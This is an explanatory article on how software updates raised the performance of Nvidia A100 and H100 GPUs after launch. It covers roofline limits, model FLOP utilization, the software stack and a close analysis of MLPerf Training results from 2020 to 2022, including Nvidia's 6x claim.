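# How software has raised the performance of Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs after launch

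## Peak speed, attained speed and what software can change

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that runs many simple calculations at the same time. AI companies use data-center GPUs to train and run neural networks. Two of the most common models are Nvidia's A100, launched in May 2020, and its successor the H100, announced in March 2022. A GPU's silicon stays the same after sale, but its speed on a given job often rises for years because Nvidia and outside programmers keep rewriting the several layers of software that run the job on the chip. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) reported that newer software alone raised training throughput for a GPT-3-sized language model by 57% between January and December 2024 on 128 of Nvidia's own H100s.

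A same-hardware gain is the ratio of new to old performance on one GPU model and one workload when only the software has changed. Such gains are possible because GPUs usually run far below their specified peak speed. How much software can add depends on the size and cause of this shortfall.

### Why a chip runs below its specification

A GPU's specification lists its peak throughput, the most arithmetic operations per second that the chip can perform in a given number format. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. The usual unit is the TFLOPS, a trillion floating-point operations per second.

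The A100's 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOPS is calculated from the chip's specifications rather than measured. According to Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, the chip has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that execute instructions, and a clock rate of 1.41 GHz. Each SM can complete 1,024 16-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle, and each multiply-add counts as two operations, so the peak is 108 × 1.41 billion × 1,024 × 2, or about 312 trillion operations per second. Nvidia notes beside its table of A100 peaks that they are based on the boost clock. A chip working at its power limit may run slower.

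Nearly all of the peak comes from Tensor Cores, circuits inside each SM that multiply small blocks of matrices. They suit neural networks, whose arithmetic is mostly general matrix multiplication (GEMM). Other operations run on much slower circuits. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) gives the H100's speed as 989 TFLOPS for 16-bit matrix arithmetic but only 3.9 TFLOPS for special functions such as exponentials. Language models need exponentials in every attention layer, where the model relates each word to the others.

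The main memory of these GPUs is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits outside the processor die. According to Shah and colleagues, an H100 has 80 GB of HBM that delivers 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), a 50 MB on-chip cache that delivers 12 TB/s, and 228 KB of shared memory per SM, which delivers about 31 TB/s across all SMs. The A100 has the same arrangement on a smaller scale. Slides from ALCF (2021), Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility, list a 40 MB cache, 192 KB of fast memory per SM, and HBM bandwidth of 1.555 TB/s. The on-chip memory holds less than a thousandth of a large language model, so the GPU has to load data from HBM repeatedly.

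### The roofline model

A kernel is a single program launched on the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication. It reads its inputs from memory, does its arithmetic and writes the result back. If the transfers and the arithmetic overlap perfectly, the kernel takes as long as the slower of the two:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak throughput) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Dividing the number of operations by this time gives the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed for ordinary multicore processors:

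attainable throughput = the smaller of (peak throughput) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations per byte moved to or from main memory. On a graph of throughput against intensity, the formula appears as a slope that meets a flat roof at the ridge point. For an 80 GB A100 with 2.039 TB/s of bandwidth, the ridge point is 312 ÷ 2.039, or about 153 operations per byte. Kernels below that intensity are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

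Large matrix multiplications have high arithmetic intensity. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the intensity of a 16-bit matrix multiplication (GEMM) as MNK ÷ (MK + NK + MN), where M, N and K are the matrix dimensions. When all three are 8,192, the intensity is 2,730 operations per byte, and Tensor Core speed limits performance. Reducing N to 128 lowers the intensity to 124, which makes the same operation memory-bound on an A100. Layer normalization, a routine step in language models, performs fewer than 10 operations per byte.

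Utilization can be very low during text generation, which has two phases. Prefill reads the whole prompt at once, and decode produces the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Prefill consists of large matrix multiplications and is compute-bound. In decode for a single user, the GPU reads every weight of the model from HBM to produce each token. Each 16-bit weight is two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is one operation per byte. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that a model with 140 GB of weights reaches about 0.6% of peak throughput on A100s under these conditions. Better matrix kernels cannot raise that figure, because memory bandwidth sets it.

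Software can, however, batch requests from many users so that they share each reading of the weights. With 100 requests in a batch, the weight multiplications reach roughly 100 operations per byte. But each request also has its own KV cache (the stored attention keys and values of earlier tokens), which decode reads again for every new token. Attention during decode therefore stays memory-bound at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) points out.

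A kernel can also fall short of both limits because it has too little parallel work. A GPU multiplies matrices by dividing the output into tiles and assigning them to its SMs. Nvidia describes a multiplication on the A100 that yields 108 tiles, one for each SM. Widening one matrix from 1,536 to 1,544 columns, without changing the tile size, raises the count to 117. The last nine tiles need a second round in which 99 SMs sit idle, and the running time roughly doubles.

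Williams and colleagues drew a series of "ceilings" below the roof, each of which a program can pass only after a particular optimization. On one AMD processor of the period, with a peak of 17.6 billion operations per second, code that lacked the main arithmetic optimizations could reach no more than 2.2 billion. Other optimizations instead raise the arithmetic intensity by cutting memory traffic. The most important of these on GPUs is kernel fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results do not have to be written to HBM and read back.

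Software tends to limit a new GPU's speed in many ways at first. The H100 introduced a hardware unit for bulk memory copies and Tensor Cores that can run while other circuits do other work. Kernels written for the A100 run on an H100 without using either. Shah and colleagues found that FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, reached only 35% of the H100's peak, compared with 80–90% for good matrix-multiplication (GEMM) kernels. They thought its use of older instructions might explain part of the gap.

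### Three kinds of gain and their ceilings

One identity connects the specification to the output that a user sees:

useful output per second = peak throughput × utilization ÷ operations per unit of output

Utilization here is the share of peak throughput that the chip attains, counting every operation it executes. The unit of output might be a token, an image or a training example. Software can change each term on the right while the hardware stays the same.

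A utilization gain comes from keeping the chip busier at the same number format. The maximum speedup is one divided by the current utilization. Moving from 40% to 60% gives 1.5x and leaves at most another 1.67x. The practical limit is lower. If GEMM kernels reach 80–90% at best, a job at 60% can gain only another 1.33x to 1.5x. For memory-bound work, utilization is measured against memory bandwidth times arithmetic intensity instead of peak compute speed.

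A precision gain comes from moving work to a smaller number format that the chip already supported. For compute-bound work, the gain is at most the ratio of the two formats' peak speeds, which is 2x when an H100 switches from BF16 to FP8. The A100 has no FP8 arithmetic, but it can run 8-bit integer arithmetic at twice its 16-bit rate, an option mainly for inference (running a trained model). Memory-bound work speeds up because there are fewer bytes to move. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 can make their transfer up to 4x faster, even if the arithmetic stays in 16 bits. In the identity, this gain appears as higher utilization, although the number format causes it. Smaller formats can also degrade the results. Patel and Singh note that simple 8-bit quantization does so sharply in models beyond about 6.7 billion parameters, because a few values grow far larger than the rest, and that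 later methods work around this.

A work-saving gain comes from doing less computation for the same result. For example, training software often pads short texts with blank tokens to a common length, and code that skips the padding avoids processing those tokens. If a share *w* of all operations is unnecessary, removing them makes the software at most 1 ÷ (1 − *w*) times as fast. The limit on this gain depends on how much unnecessary work the old software did, not on the chip's specification.

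The gains multiply, as the table illustrates with a hypothetical job. The job is to train a 10-billion-parameter model on one H100, which takes about 60 billion operations per token. Padding initially makes up a fifth of all tokens.

| Software state | Peak (TFLOPS) | Utilization | Billion operations per useful token | Useful tokens per second | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 989 | 40% | 75 | 5,280 | – |
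| Better kernels | 989 | 60% | 75 | 7,920 | 1.5x |
| No padding | 989 | 60% | 60 | 9,890 | 1.25x |
| FP8 in place of BF16 | 1,979 | 45% | 60 | 14,840 | 1.5x |

The total speedup is 2.8x. In the last step, peak speed doubles but utilization falls, because memory traffic and operations outside the Tensor Cores do not speed up in proportion. This is common, so utilization is a poor guide to speed whenever the number format changes.

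### Model FLOP utilization

Published results seldom count every operation that a chip executes. They report model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of peak throughput that goes into the arithmetic the model requires. Google researchers introduced the measure in 2022 with their language model PaLM. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, write it as

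MFU = tokens per second × operations required per token ÷ peak throughput

Training a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, requires about 6*N* + 12*LHQT* operations per token, where *N* is the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers, *H* the number of attention heads, *Q* the size of each head and *T* the length of the text. The 6 is the sum of two operations per parameter on the forward pass through the network and four on the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights. The second term covers attention.

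MFU counts only the operations that the model itself requires, not any extra work the software makes the chip do. Many training programs discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. MFU excludes this repeated work, so removing it raises MFU even if the chip is no busier than before. A reported rise in MFU can therefore come partly from avoiding extra work and partly from using the chip more fully.

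MFU also differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display, which is the share of time when at least one kernel is running. Enskat and Wiesner trained small language models on six types of GPU, using one GPU at a time and no fast attention kernels. With one text per batch, MFU was around 1% while Nvidia's tools showed 40–55% utilization. With 128 texts per batch, MFU reached 28–44% and displayed utilization was near 90%.

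Counting rules still vary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out recomputation and the attention term, and measures against the dense BF16 peak of a B300, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. It reports 21% of that peak for pretraining at a steady pace, and an average of 18% when the warm-up after restarts is included. Both figures describe the same training run, so a before-and-after comparison needs to use the same rule for both measurements.

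### The layers of software

Between a user's model and the Tensor Cores lie several layers, most of them from Nvidia.

| Layer | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Driver | Loading programs onto the GPU, allocating its memory, managing clocks and power |
| CUDA | The language, compiler and runtime with which programmers write and launch kernels |
| cuBLAS | GEMM kernels, and the choice among them for each matrix size |
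| cuDNN | Kernels for other neural-network operations, such as convolution and attention |
| NCCL | Communication between GPUs |
| Frameworks (PyTorch, Megatron-LM) | Which operations run, in what order and format, and how a model spreads over many GPUs |
| Serving engines (vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM) | Which users' requests share a batch, and how the KV cache fits in memory |

A change low in this stack can speed up programs without any work by their programmers. When a framework calls cuBLAS to multiply matrices, a rule in the library selects the tile size predicted to be fastest, so a better rule helps every model that uses the library. Older versions of cuBLAS could use the Tensor Cores only if the matrix dimensions were multiples of certain numbers. Version 11 lifted that restriction, and Nvidia measured speedups of 2x to 4x for the affected 16-bit multiplications on the V100, the A100's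 predecessor. Nvidia has continued to improve the library, and lists new data types, new selection rules and faster kernels for cuBLAS 12.9.

NCCL occupies SMs while it moves data between GPUs, which leaves fewer for arithmetic. Patel and Nishball credit the H100's improvement during 2024 partly to NCCL routines that need fewer SMs and partly to better fused kernels in cuDNN and cuBLAS, but they give no separate figure for either. It is hard to assign a gain to one software layer because updates usually replace several together.

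Weak software can cancel a hardware advantage. AMD's MI300X has a 16-bit peak of 1,307 TFLOPS, well above the H100's, but in independent tests that Patel and Singh cite, it reached about 620 TFLOPS and ran slower than the H100. They attribute this to AMD's less mature libraries.

### A100 and H100 specifications

"A100" and "H100" each refer to several products. SXM versions sit on Nvidia's own server boards, while PCIe versions are cards for standard servers. The H100 NVL is a later PCIe card. The A100 figures below come from Nvidia's data sheet (2021), and the H100 figures come from Nvidia's product page and data sheet. The ridge points are calculated from these figures by division.

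| Product | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Dense BF16 (TFLOPS) | Dense FP8 (TFLOPS) | Maximum power (W) | BF16 ridge point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB PCIe | 40 GB | 1.555 | 312 | none | 250 | 201 |
| A100 40 GB SXM | 40 GB | 1.555 | 312 | none | 400 | 201 |
| A100 80 GB PCIe | 80 GB | 1.935 | 312 | none | 300 | 161 |
| A100 80 GB SXM | 80 GB | 2.039 | 312 | none | 400 | 153 |
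| H100 PCIe | 80 GB | 2.0 | 757 | 1,513 | 350 | 378 |
| H100 NVL | 94 GB | 3.9 | 836 | 1,671 | 400 | 214 |
| H100 SXM | 80 GB | 3.35 | 989 | 1,979 | 700 | 295 |

Nvidia's H100 pages list BF16 and FP8 figures twice as high as these. The higher figures apply only with structured sparsity, a feature that skips half of the values in a matrix when they are zero in a regular pattern. Ordinary training and inference do not use it, so the dense figure is the right denominator for MFU. The figure 1,979 TFLOPS is easy to misread because it is both the H100 SXM's sparse BF16 peak and its dense FP8 peak. Lockwood lists the sparse and dense figures side by side. Texts from 2022 may also give 1,000 TFLOPS, Nvidia's preliminary estimate when it announced the chip (Nvidia, 2022).

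A comparison on "the same GPU" may involve different hardware, because the A100 and H100 each come in more than one variant. An 80 GB A100 has the same arithmetic peak as a 40 GB one but up to 31% more bandwidth, and its larger memory allows larger batches. In Nvidia's tests, the 80 GB version was up to 1.25x as fast in speech recognition and up to 2x as fast in a data-analytics benchmark. The H100 variants differ more. The SXM version has 132 SMs against 114 in the PCIe version, with 1.3 times the arithmetic peak and almost 1.7 times the bandwidth. Testing old software on the PCIe card and new software on the SXM module could therefore show a large speedup even if the software had not improved. The H200, which often appears alongside the H100 in benchmarks, has the H100's arithmetic peak but comes with 141 GB of memory at 4.8 TB/s.

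From the A100 80 GB SXM to the H100 SXM, peak BF16 arithmetic grew 3.2x but bandwidth only 1.6x, which raised the ridge point from 153 to 295 operations per byte. An operation that performs 200 operations per byte is therefore compute-bound on the A100 and memory-bound on the H100, so *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of language-model inference, has to model each GPU's roofline separately. The higher ridge point also makes it harder to keep the H100's arithmetic units busy, which leaves more unused performance for software to recover after launch.

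Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, but large deployments came later. Patel and Nishball imply in one passage that these began around January 2023 and in another that they began around May 2023. A gain "two years after launch" may therefore refer to software that customers had used at scale for only about a year.

### What MLPerf measures

Much of the evidence that can be tied to a date for both GPUs comes from MLPerf, the benchmark suites of the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run fixed AI tasks on their own systems and submit the results in dated rounds. MLCommons publishes the results with each system's hardware and software configuration. Nvidia has entered the same GPU models in successive rounds, so the results can show how performance improved on the same hardware.

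MLPerf Training measures the time a system needs to train a given model to a target quality. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the target is 75.9% accuracy. A shortcut that speeds up each training step but slows learning requires more steps, and the score reflects both effects. Better training settings can also shorten the run, even if the GPUs process no more data per second. Larger clusters spend more time on communication and often need more passes over the data, so a fair comparison keeps the number of GPUs constant.

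MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system answers requests using a trained model. In the offline scenario, all requests are available at the start and the score is throughput. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random intervals, and the score is the highest request rate at which the system meets a latency limit for nearly all of them. Language models have separate limits for the wait for the first token and the pace of the tokens that follow. The server score is usually lower because the system cannot wait to collect the most efficient batch.

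In the closed division, submitters must all use an equivalent model, but they may choose smaller number formats if accuracy stays close enough to a reference, typically at least 99% of it. An improvement between two rounds can therefore combine all three kinds of gain. MLCommons also changes the models, targets and latency limits over time, so two results are comparable only if they share the same benchmark version, GPU variant and number of GPUs.

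## The A100 in MLPerf Training, 2020 to 2022

Nvidia first entered the A100 in MLPerf Training in round v0.7, whose results Synced covered on 29 July 2020 (*MLPerf Training v0.7 Results Released*). Round v2.0 followed in June 2022 (insideHPC, *MLPerf*, 2022). Five tasks ran in all four rounds of this period: BERT, which learns language by predicting hidden words; DLRM, which recommends items to users; Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects in images; ResNet-50, which classifies images; and MiniGo, which learns Go by playing against itself.

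The table gives the time one A100 would need for each task, which Nvidia calculates by multiplying the training time of an eight-GPU server by eight. The 2020 times, which Nvidia published in hours, are converted to minutes. The last column is the gain Nvidia reported in 2022.

| Task | v0.7 (July 2020) | v1.0 (mid-2021) | v1.1 (December 2021) | v2.0 (June 2022) | Reported gain, v0.7 to v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
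| BERT | 392 | 169 | 160 | 127 | 2.69x |
| DLRM | 26.4 | 15.3 | 13.7 | 12.8 | 2.08x |
| Mask R-CNN | 657 | 400 | 369 | 327 | 2.01x |
| ResNet-50 | 318 | 219 | 233 | 218 | 1.46x |
| MiniGo | 2,398 | 2,156 | 2,119 | 2,045 | 1.17x |

The geometric mean of the five gains is 1.81x over 23 months, or about 36% a year. Individual gains ranged from 9% a year for MiniGo to 68% for BERT. The mean leaves out tasks that MLCommons dropped during this period. One of them, the object detector SSD, had gained about 1.2x by its last round, v1.1, and including it lowers the mean to 1.7x.

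For four of the tasks, dividing the 2020 time by the 2022 time gives the speedup Nvidia reports. For BERT, this gives 3.09x, but Nvidia reports 2.69x. According to a footnote in Nvidia's *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI*, written for the next round, Nvidia adjusted its first A100 results to compare throughput because MLPerf had raised some accuracy requirements. This only partly explains the difference. A higher target lengthens the later run, so correcting for that alone would increase the speedup, but Nvidia's correction reduces it. If 2.69x is a ratio of throughputs, the 2022 run must have reached its target after about 13% fewer training examples, whether because of other rule changes or better training settings.

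### Why some tasks gained more than others

Tasks that were new to the benchmark tended to improve most. BERT and DLRM joined MLPerf in v0.7, so Nvidia's first A100 entries for those tasks were also its first MLPerf entries for them. For ResNet-50, Nvidia built its 2020 entry on code it had tuned in earlier rounds. Speech recognition (RNN-T) and medical image segmentation (3D U-Net) joined in v1.0, and each sped up by 1.35x over the following year, while ResNet-50 gained less than 1%.

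MiniGo spends much of its time on work other than training the network. Nvidia describes its 2020 entry as a loop in which a C++ Go engine plays games with the current network and a separate process trains a new network on those games. The game-playing part already used Nvidia's TensorRT inference software at 16-bit precision. Faster training kernels speed up only part of this loop, and Nvidia describes no work specific to MiniGo in its technical accounts of the next three rounds.

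BERT had the most unnecessary work to remove. Training software usually padded every example to 512 tokens. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (Krell, Perez and colleagues, 2021) found that, at that length, 4.17 billion of the 8.33 billion tokens in BERT's Wikipedia training data were padding. Only 23.5% of the examples filled all 512 positions. Skipping the padding could therefore about double the training speed.

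Nvidia first removed the padding in v1.0, according to *Boosting Distributed Training Performance of the Unpadded BERT Model* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022). Unpadded code stores the real tokens of all examples end to end and keeps a list of where each example starts. Most layers process each token separately and need little change. Attention relates tokens within an example to one another, so it needs a special fused kernel that keeps the examples separate. Zeng and colleagues measured a speedup of about 2.3x from unpadding in their own version, written at the Chinese company Baidu. The part above 2x may come from attention, whose computation grows with the square of the padded length.

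If unpadding also made Nvidia's code 2x to 2.3x faster, the other changes to BERT together gave a speedup of only 1.2x to 1.35x, less than ResNet-50's total. BERT's larger gain would then come mainly from avoiding computation on padding, and a team whose 2020 software already skipped padding would have seen a much smaller improvement.

Removing padding can also leave one GPU with many more real tokens to process than another. This slows training because GPUs that train a model together exchange their results after every step, and each must wait for the slowest. Nvidia's v1.0 code therefore gathered the examples from all GPUs, sorted them by length and dealt them out in turn, so that every GPU received nearly the same number of tokens. This sorting ran on the GPUs, which were already more than 98% busy. Zeng and colleagues moved it to the server's processors (CPUs), which prepared the next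 batch while the GPUs trained on the current one.

### Tile sizes and fused kernels

The remaining gains came from many smaller changes, several of them in the cuDNN and cuBLAS libraries. One was the choice of tile size. A poorly chosen tile can leave SMs idle and can also make them calculate unneeded values. Suppose a GEMM's output has 32 rows and 256 columns, and the kernel uses tiles of 64 by 256. One tile covers the output, but half of its arithmetic goes into rows that do not exist. With 96 rows, two tiles cover 128 rows and waste a quarter of the arithmetic. Tiles of 32 by 256 waste nothing in either case.

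3D U-Net has several large layers with only 32 input channels, but the default cuDNN kernel for calculating their weight gradients used 64-row tiles. For v2.0, Nvidia added kernels with 32-row tiles, which sped up training on a single server by over 5%. If the new kernels were twice as fast, the affected operations had previously taken about a tenth of the training time. Larger tiles reuse each loaded value more often, so smaller tiles are not always faster. ResNet-50 throughput in large clusters rose by more than 4% in v2.0 after Nvidia improved the cuDNN kernels and how they were selected.

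Another group of changes fused operations. A GEMM usually feeds an activation function, a simple operation on each output value. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative values with zero, and GELU is a smoother version. Nvidia used a separate GELU kernel in BERT until v2.0. Fusing it with the preceding GEMM raised throughput by 2–4%, and the gain was larger with more examples per GPU.

Kernels can also be combined in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients used to correct the weights. By v1.0, Nvidia's recommendation software HugeCTR was using cuBLAS kernels that combined a GEMM with the gradients of the ReLU activation and of the bias, a constant that the layer adds to each output. In v1.1, Nvidia extended the technique to layers where the bias gradient had still required its own kernel, and gained up to 3%. HugeCTR also began writing a 16-bit copy of each weight in the same kernel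 that updated the 32-bit original, which saved another pass through memory.

BERT's attention kernel divided its work into one block for each combination of an example and an attention head. BERT has 16 heads, so a GPU with five examples had 80 blocks, which left at least 28 of the A100's 108 SMs idle. For v1.1, Nvidia also divided each example along its length, which made training about 8% faster on the largest clusters, where each GPU holds very few examples.

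### Launch overhead and communication

A CPU normally launches a GPU's kernels one at a time. Each launch takes the CPU roughly the same time whether the kernel processes one example or a hundred. When thousands of GPUs share a training run, each receives a small batch and finishes its kernels quickly, so it may sit idle until the CPU launches the next one. CUDA Graphs, a feature of Nvidia's CUDA software, lets a program record a sequence of kernels once and then launch the whole sequence with a single command.

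Nvidia's *MLPerf v1.0 Training Benchmarks* attributes a 1.7x speedup of BERT on 4,096 GPUs to CUDA Graphs alone. In Mask R-CNN with one image per GPU, the part of the network that Nvidia recorded as a graph took 6 milliseconds instead of 31, and the benchmark as a whole ran more than twice as fast. Nvidia also had to remove points in the code where the CPU waited for the GPU to finish, because a graph cannot include them. In v1.1 it recorded entire training steps, including the communication between GPUs, which gave a further speedup of 6% on ResNet-50 and about 3% on BERT at large scale. Eight-GPU servers benefit less, because each GPU has enough work to stay busy while the CPU launches the next kernels.

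CUDA Graphs conflicted with unpadding because a graph needs fixed-size buffers, while the number of real tokens changes with every batch. In v2.0, Nvidia addressed this with sequence packing, which joins several short examples into one 512-token sample. Krell and colleagues at the British chip company Graphcore had already published such a method. They combined up to three examples whose lengths add up to almost exactly 512, filling 99.7% of positions with real tokens. A mask keeps the model from relating words in one example to words in another. On Graphcore's own processors, the mask and related changes reduced throughput by about 4%, so the speedup was 1.91x instead of the theoretical 2x.

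Nvidia also packed up to three examples into each sample, with an algorithm that it says it adapted from another company's work in v1.1. With packing, the buffers had a fixed size and only the number of examples varied, so five to seven recorded graphs were enough for a batch of two samples. Packing improved BERT's results by 33% on 1,024 GPUs and by 10% on 4,096. Nvidia kept the unpadded code for small clusters in v2.0, so packing did not contribute to the 2.69x in the table.

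Communication between GPUs can also leave their arithmetic units idle. DLRM stores large tables of numbers that represent users and items, and spreads them over many GPUs. In every training step the GPUs exchange table entries, run a conventional network on them, and then combine their gradients. In v1.1 Nvidia rearranged these stages so that some calculations ran while data was in transit. For example, while the GPUs exchanged entries for one step, they worked out which entries the next step would need. Better overlap improved DLRM by up to 27% on large clusters and Mask R-CNN by up to 10%.

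The next table sorts the main changes into the three kinds of gain. The percentages come from different rounds and cluster sizes, so multiplying them does not reproduce the gains per GPU.

| Change | Kind of gain | Reported contribution | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpadding | Work-saving | About 2.3x in Baidu's version | BERT |
| Sequence packing | Work-saving, and utilization because CUDA Graphs can run | 10–33% | BERT on 1,024 to 4,096 GPUs |
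| Smaller tiles in cuDNN | Work-saving | Over 5% | 3D U-Net on one server |
| Better cuDNN kernels and selection | Mostly utilization | Over 4% | ResNet-50 on large clusters |
| Fusing a GEMM with GELU | Utilization | 2–4% | BERT |
| Fusing a GEMM with the bias gradient | Utilization | Up to 3% | BERT and DLRM |
| CUDA Graphs | Utilization | 1.7x in v1.0, up to 6% more in v1.1 | BERT and ResNet-50 on large clusters |
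| Overlap of communication and arithmetic | Utilization | Up to 27% | DLRM on large clusters |

Smaller tiles count as saving work because the old kernel performed the useless multiplications. Nvidia describes the result as better utilization, which is also correct if utilization counts only the arithmetic the model requires.

Nvidia does not report switching to a smaller arithmetic format to speed up any of the five tasks. The A100 has no FP8 arithmetic, and 16-bit training was already common in 2020. The closest example is in Mask R-CNN, where Nvidia used true-or-false values instead of 16-bit numbers to record which values ReLU had set to zero. This reduced memory traffic without affecting the arithmetic.

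### Larger clusters and the 6x claim

Nvidia also reports gains for what it calls max-scale training, based on its fastest time in each round regardless of how many GPUs it used. From v0.7 to v2.0, these gains were 5.66x for DLRM (which Nvidia rounds to 5.7x in its summary), 4.48x for BERT, 3.39x for Mask R-CNN, 2.38x for ResNet-50 and 1.05x for MiniGo.

The 5.66x DLRM speedup came more from additional hardware than from software. Nvidia's fastest DLRM result in 2020 took 3.33 minutes on a single eight-GPU server, and Nvidia used the same entry for the per-GPU figure. The 2022 result took 0.59 minutes on 112 GPUs (Narasimhan, *NVIDIA, Partners Show Leading AI Performance and Versatility in MLPerf*). Eight A100s with the 2022 software needed about 1.6 minutes. The 5.66x is therefore the product of a 2.08x speedup on the same number of GPUs and a 2.7x speedup from using 14 times as many. Total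 GPU time rose from 27 to 66 minutes, so the faster run would have cost a customer paying by the GPU-hour about 2.5 times as much.

Software still contributed to the 2.7x. DLRM had not scaled well beyond one server, because connections between servers were about ten times slower than those inside them. In v1.0 Nvidia changed how the GPUs store and exchange the most frequently used table entries, which made a run on 14 servers worthwhile. However, this change does not help a user with one server, and the 2.7x is not a gain on the same hardware.

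Max-scale results also depend on how evenly the training data divides among the GPUs. ResNet-50 trains on about 1.28 million images, and the software fills the last batch of each pass with extra images. In v2.0, Nvidia used 4,216 GPUs with 16 images each, or 67,456 images per batch, so 19 batches covered the dataset with only about 500 extra images. Nvidia reports a 3.5% gain from this configuration, which did not require a faster chip or kernel.

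In June 2022, Narasimhan wrote that Nvidia's "platform" had delivered six times more performance in the two years since the first A100 submission, and that software had helped. That September, in a post about inference results, Nvidia made the stronger claim that A100 GPUs themselves had advanced by 6x since July 2020 "thanks to continuous improvements in NVIDIA AI software." Neither text identifies the benchmark behind the number.

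The only gain close to 6x in Nvidia's v2.0 results is DLRM's 5.66x, so the claim is most likely that figure rounded up. If so, it compares 112 GPUs with eight and attributes the whole difference to software. DLRM's gain is also the largest of five tasks. The geometric mean of the max-scale gains is 2.9x, and the largest gain per GPU is 2.69x. Later that year, when the H100 made its training debut at up to 6.7x the first A100 result, Nvidia put the A100's own improvement from software at 2.5x.

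### Changes to the hardware and the rules

The comparison behind Nvidia's v2.0 gains spans two versions of the A100, although Nvidia wrote that the gains came from "the same A100 Tensor Core GPU." The v0.7 results came out in July 2020, when the A100 came only with 40 GB of memory. Nvidia announced the 80 GB version that November (Smith, 2020, *NVIDIA Announces A100 80GB*). Nvidia's account of v1.0 lists the 80 GB version's faster memory among that round's hardware improvements.

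Most of the improvement came in the same round as the new memory. With Nvidia's correction for BERT, the geometric mean of the five gains is about 1.56x from v0.7 to v1.0, and only 1.16x from v1.0 to v2.0. Unpadding also arrived in v1.0, so the new memory was certainly not the only cause. Its higher bandwidth can account for at most 1.31x, the ratio of the two versions' bandwidths, and only if a task is memory-bound throughout. Dividing the overall mean of 1.81x by 1.31 leaves 1.38x, or about 18% a year, as a cautious estimate of the gain not due to bandwidth.

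Some gains cannot be attributed to software or hardware alone, because the software changes behind them needed the extra memory of the 80 GB A100. SSD training, for example, repeatedly crops different regions from the same photographs. Until v1.1, the software decoded the required region of a compressed image each time. It then began to keep fully decoded images in GPU memory, which made training 2% faster on a single server.

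Power limits probably changed too. The standard A100 SXM module draws up to 400 watts, but server makers could get a 500-watt version, which can hold higher clock speeds under load. ServeTheHome's *Inspur MLPerf Training v1.0 Insights* noted that the Chinese manufacturer Inspur entered eight-GPU servers with 500-watt A100s in v1.0. Inspur again used 500-watt A100s, with 80 GB of memory, in v1.1, according to AIwire (2021).

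Those servers matter to Nvidia's table because several of its v2.0 results are Inspur's. Nvidia's entry numbers for BERT, DLRM, Mask R-CNN and ResNet-50 match entries that Narasimhan labels as Inspur's. The MiniGo entry came from H3C, another Chinese manufacturer. Inspur's press release on Business Wire, *Inspur Information AI Servers with NVIDIA A100 Tensor Core GPUs Maintain Top Ranking*, gives a BERT time of 15.869 minutes, which matches Nvidia's 126.95 GPU-minutes divided by eight. The release also promotes Inspur's servers with eight 500-watt A100s but does not link that power limit to the BERT result. The 2020 baselines came from Nvidia's own eight-GPU systems.

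The extra power seems to have made only a small difference for BERT. Zeng and colleagues trained the model in 16.598 minutes on eight 400-watt A100s in the same round, less than 5% slower than Inspur. Their software was faster than Nvidia's on equal GPUs, so Nvidia's code would have trailed Inspur by somewhat more at 400 watts. The later figure of up to 2.5x, which compares Nvidia's own servers in both years, also suggests this, because it is lower than 2.69x even though the software was newer.

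The choice of baseline matters more for ResNet-50. In v0.7, Nvidia's server took 39.8 minutes with eight A100s, but Inspur's took 33.37 minutes with the same number, according to Business Wire. Inspur's v2.0 server took 27.2 minutes, a gain of 1.46x over Nvidia's v0.7 result but 1.23x over Inspur's own. A well-tuned server could therefore already deliver nearly half of the reported improvement in July 2020.

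The rules also changed, though not always in favor of later entries. In v1.0, MLPerf required SSD submitters to test the model's accuracy every fifth pass over the data from the start, rather than from the fortieth pass as in earlier rounds, which added eight tests to each run. Submitters could also choose new training settings, and in the same round Nvidia raised SSD's batch size from 2,048 to 3,072 images. The model then needed 75 passes over the data instead of 65, but training finished 8% sooner because each pass was faster. The time to reach a target can therefore improve even when the amount of computation rises, and a user who trains for a fixed number of passes would see a different gain.

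### Dell's results on identical servers

Dell published a better-controlled comparison over a much shorter period. It entered the same servers with the same 80 GB A100s in v1.1 and v2.0, about seven months apart, and attributes the differences in results to software alone.

| Dell system | ResNet-50 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| One server with four A100 PCIe cards | 4.54% | 3.55% |
| Two servers with four A100 SXM modules each | 4.93% | 9.30% |

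These results equal gains of 6% to 16% a year at a constant pace. They were measured after the A100 had been on sale for more than 18 months and unpadding was already in use, so they are consistent with faster progress in the first year. The lower BERT gain on the PCIe cards may reflect their 300-watt limit, since a chip at its power limit has to slow its clock when software keeps it busier. The SXM systems also used two networked servers, so they could benefit from improvements in communication.

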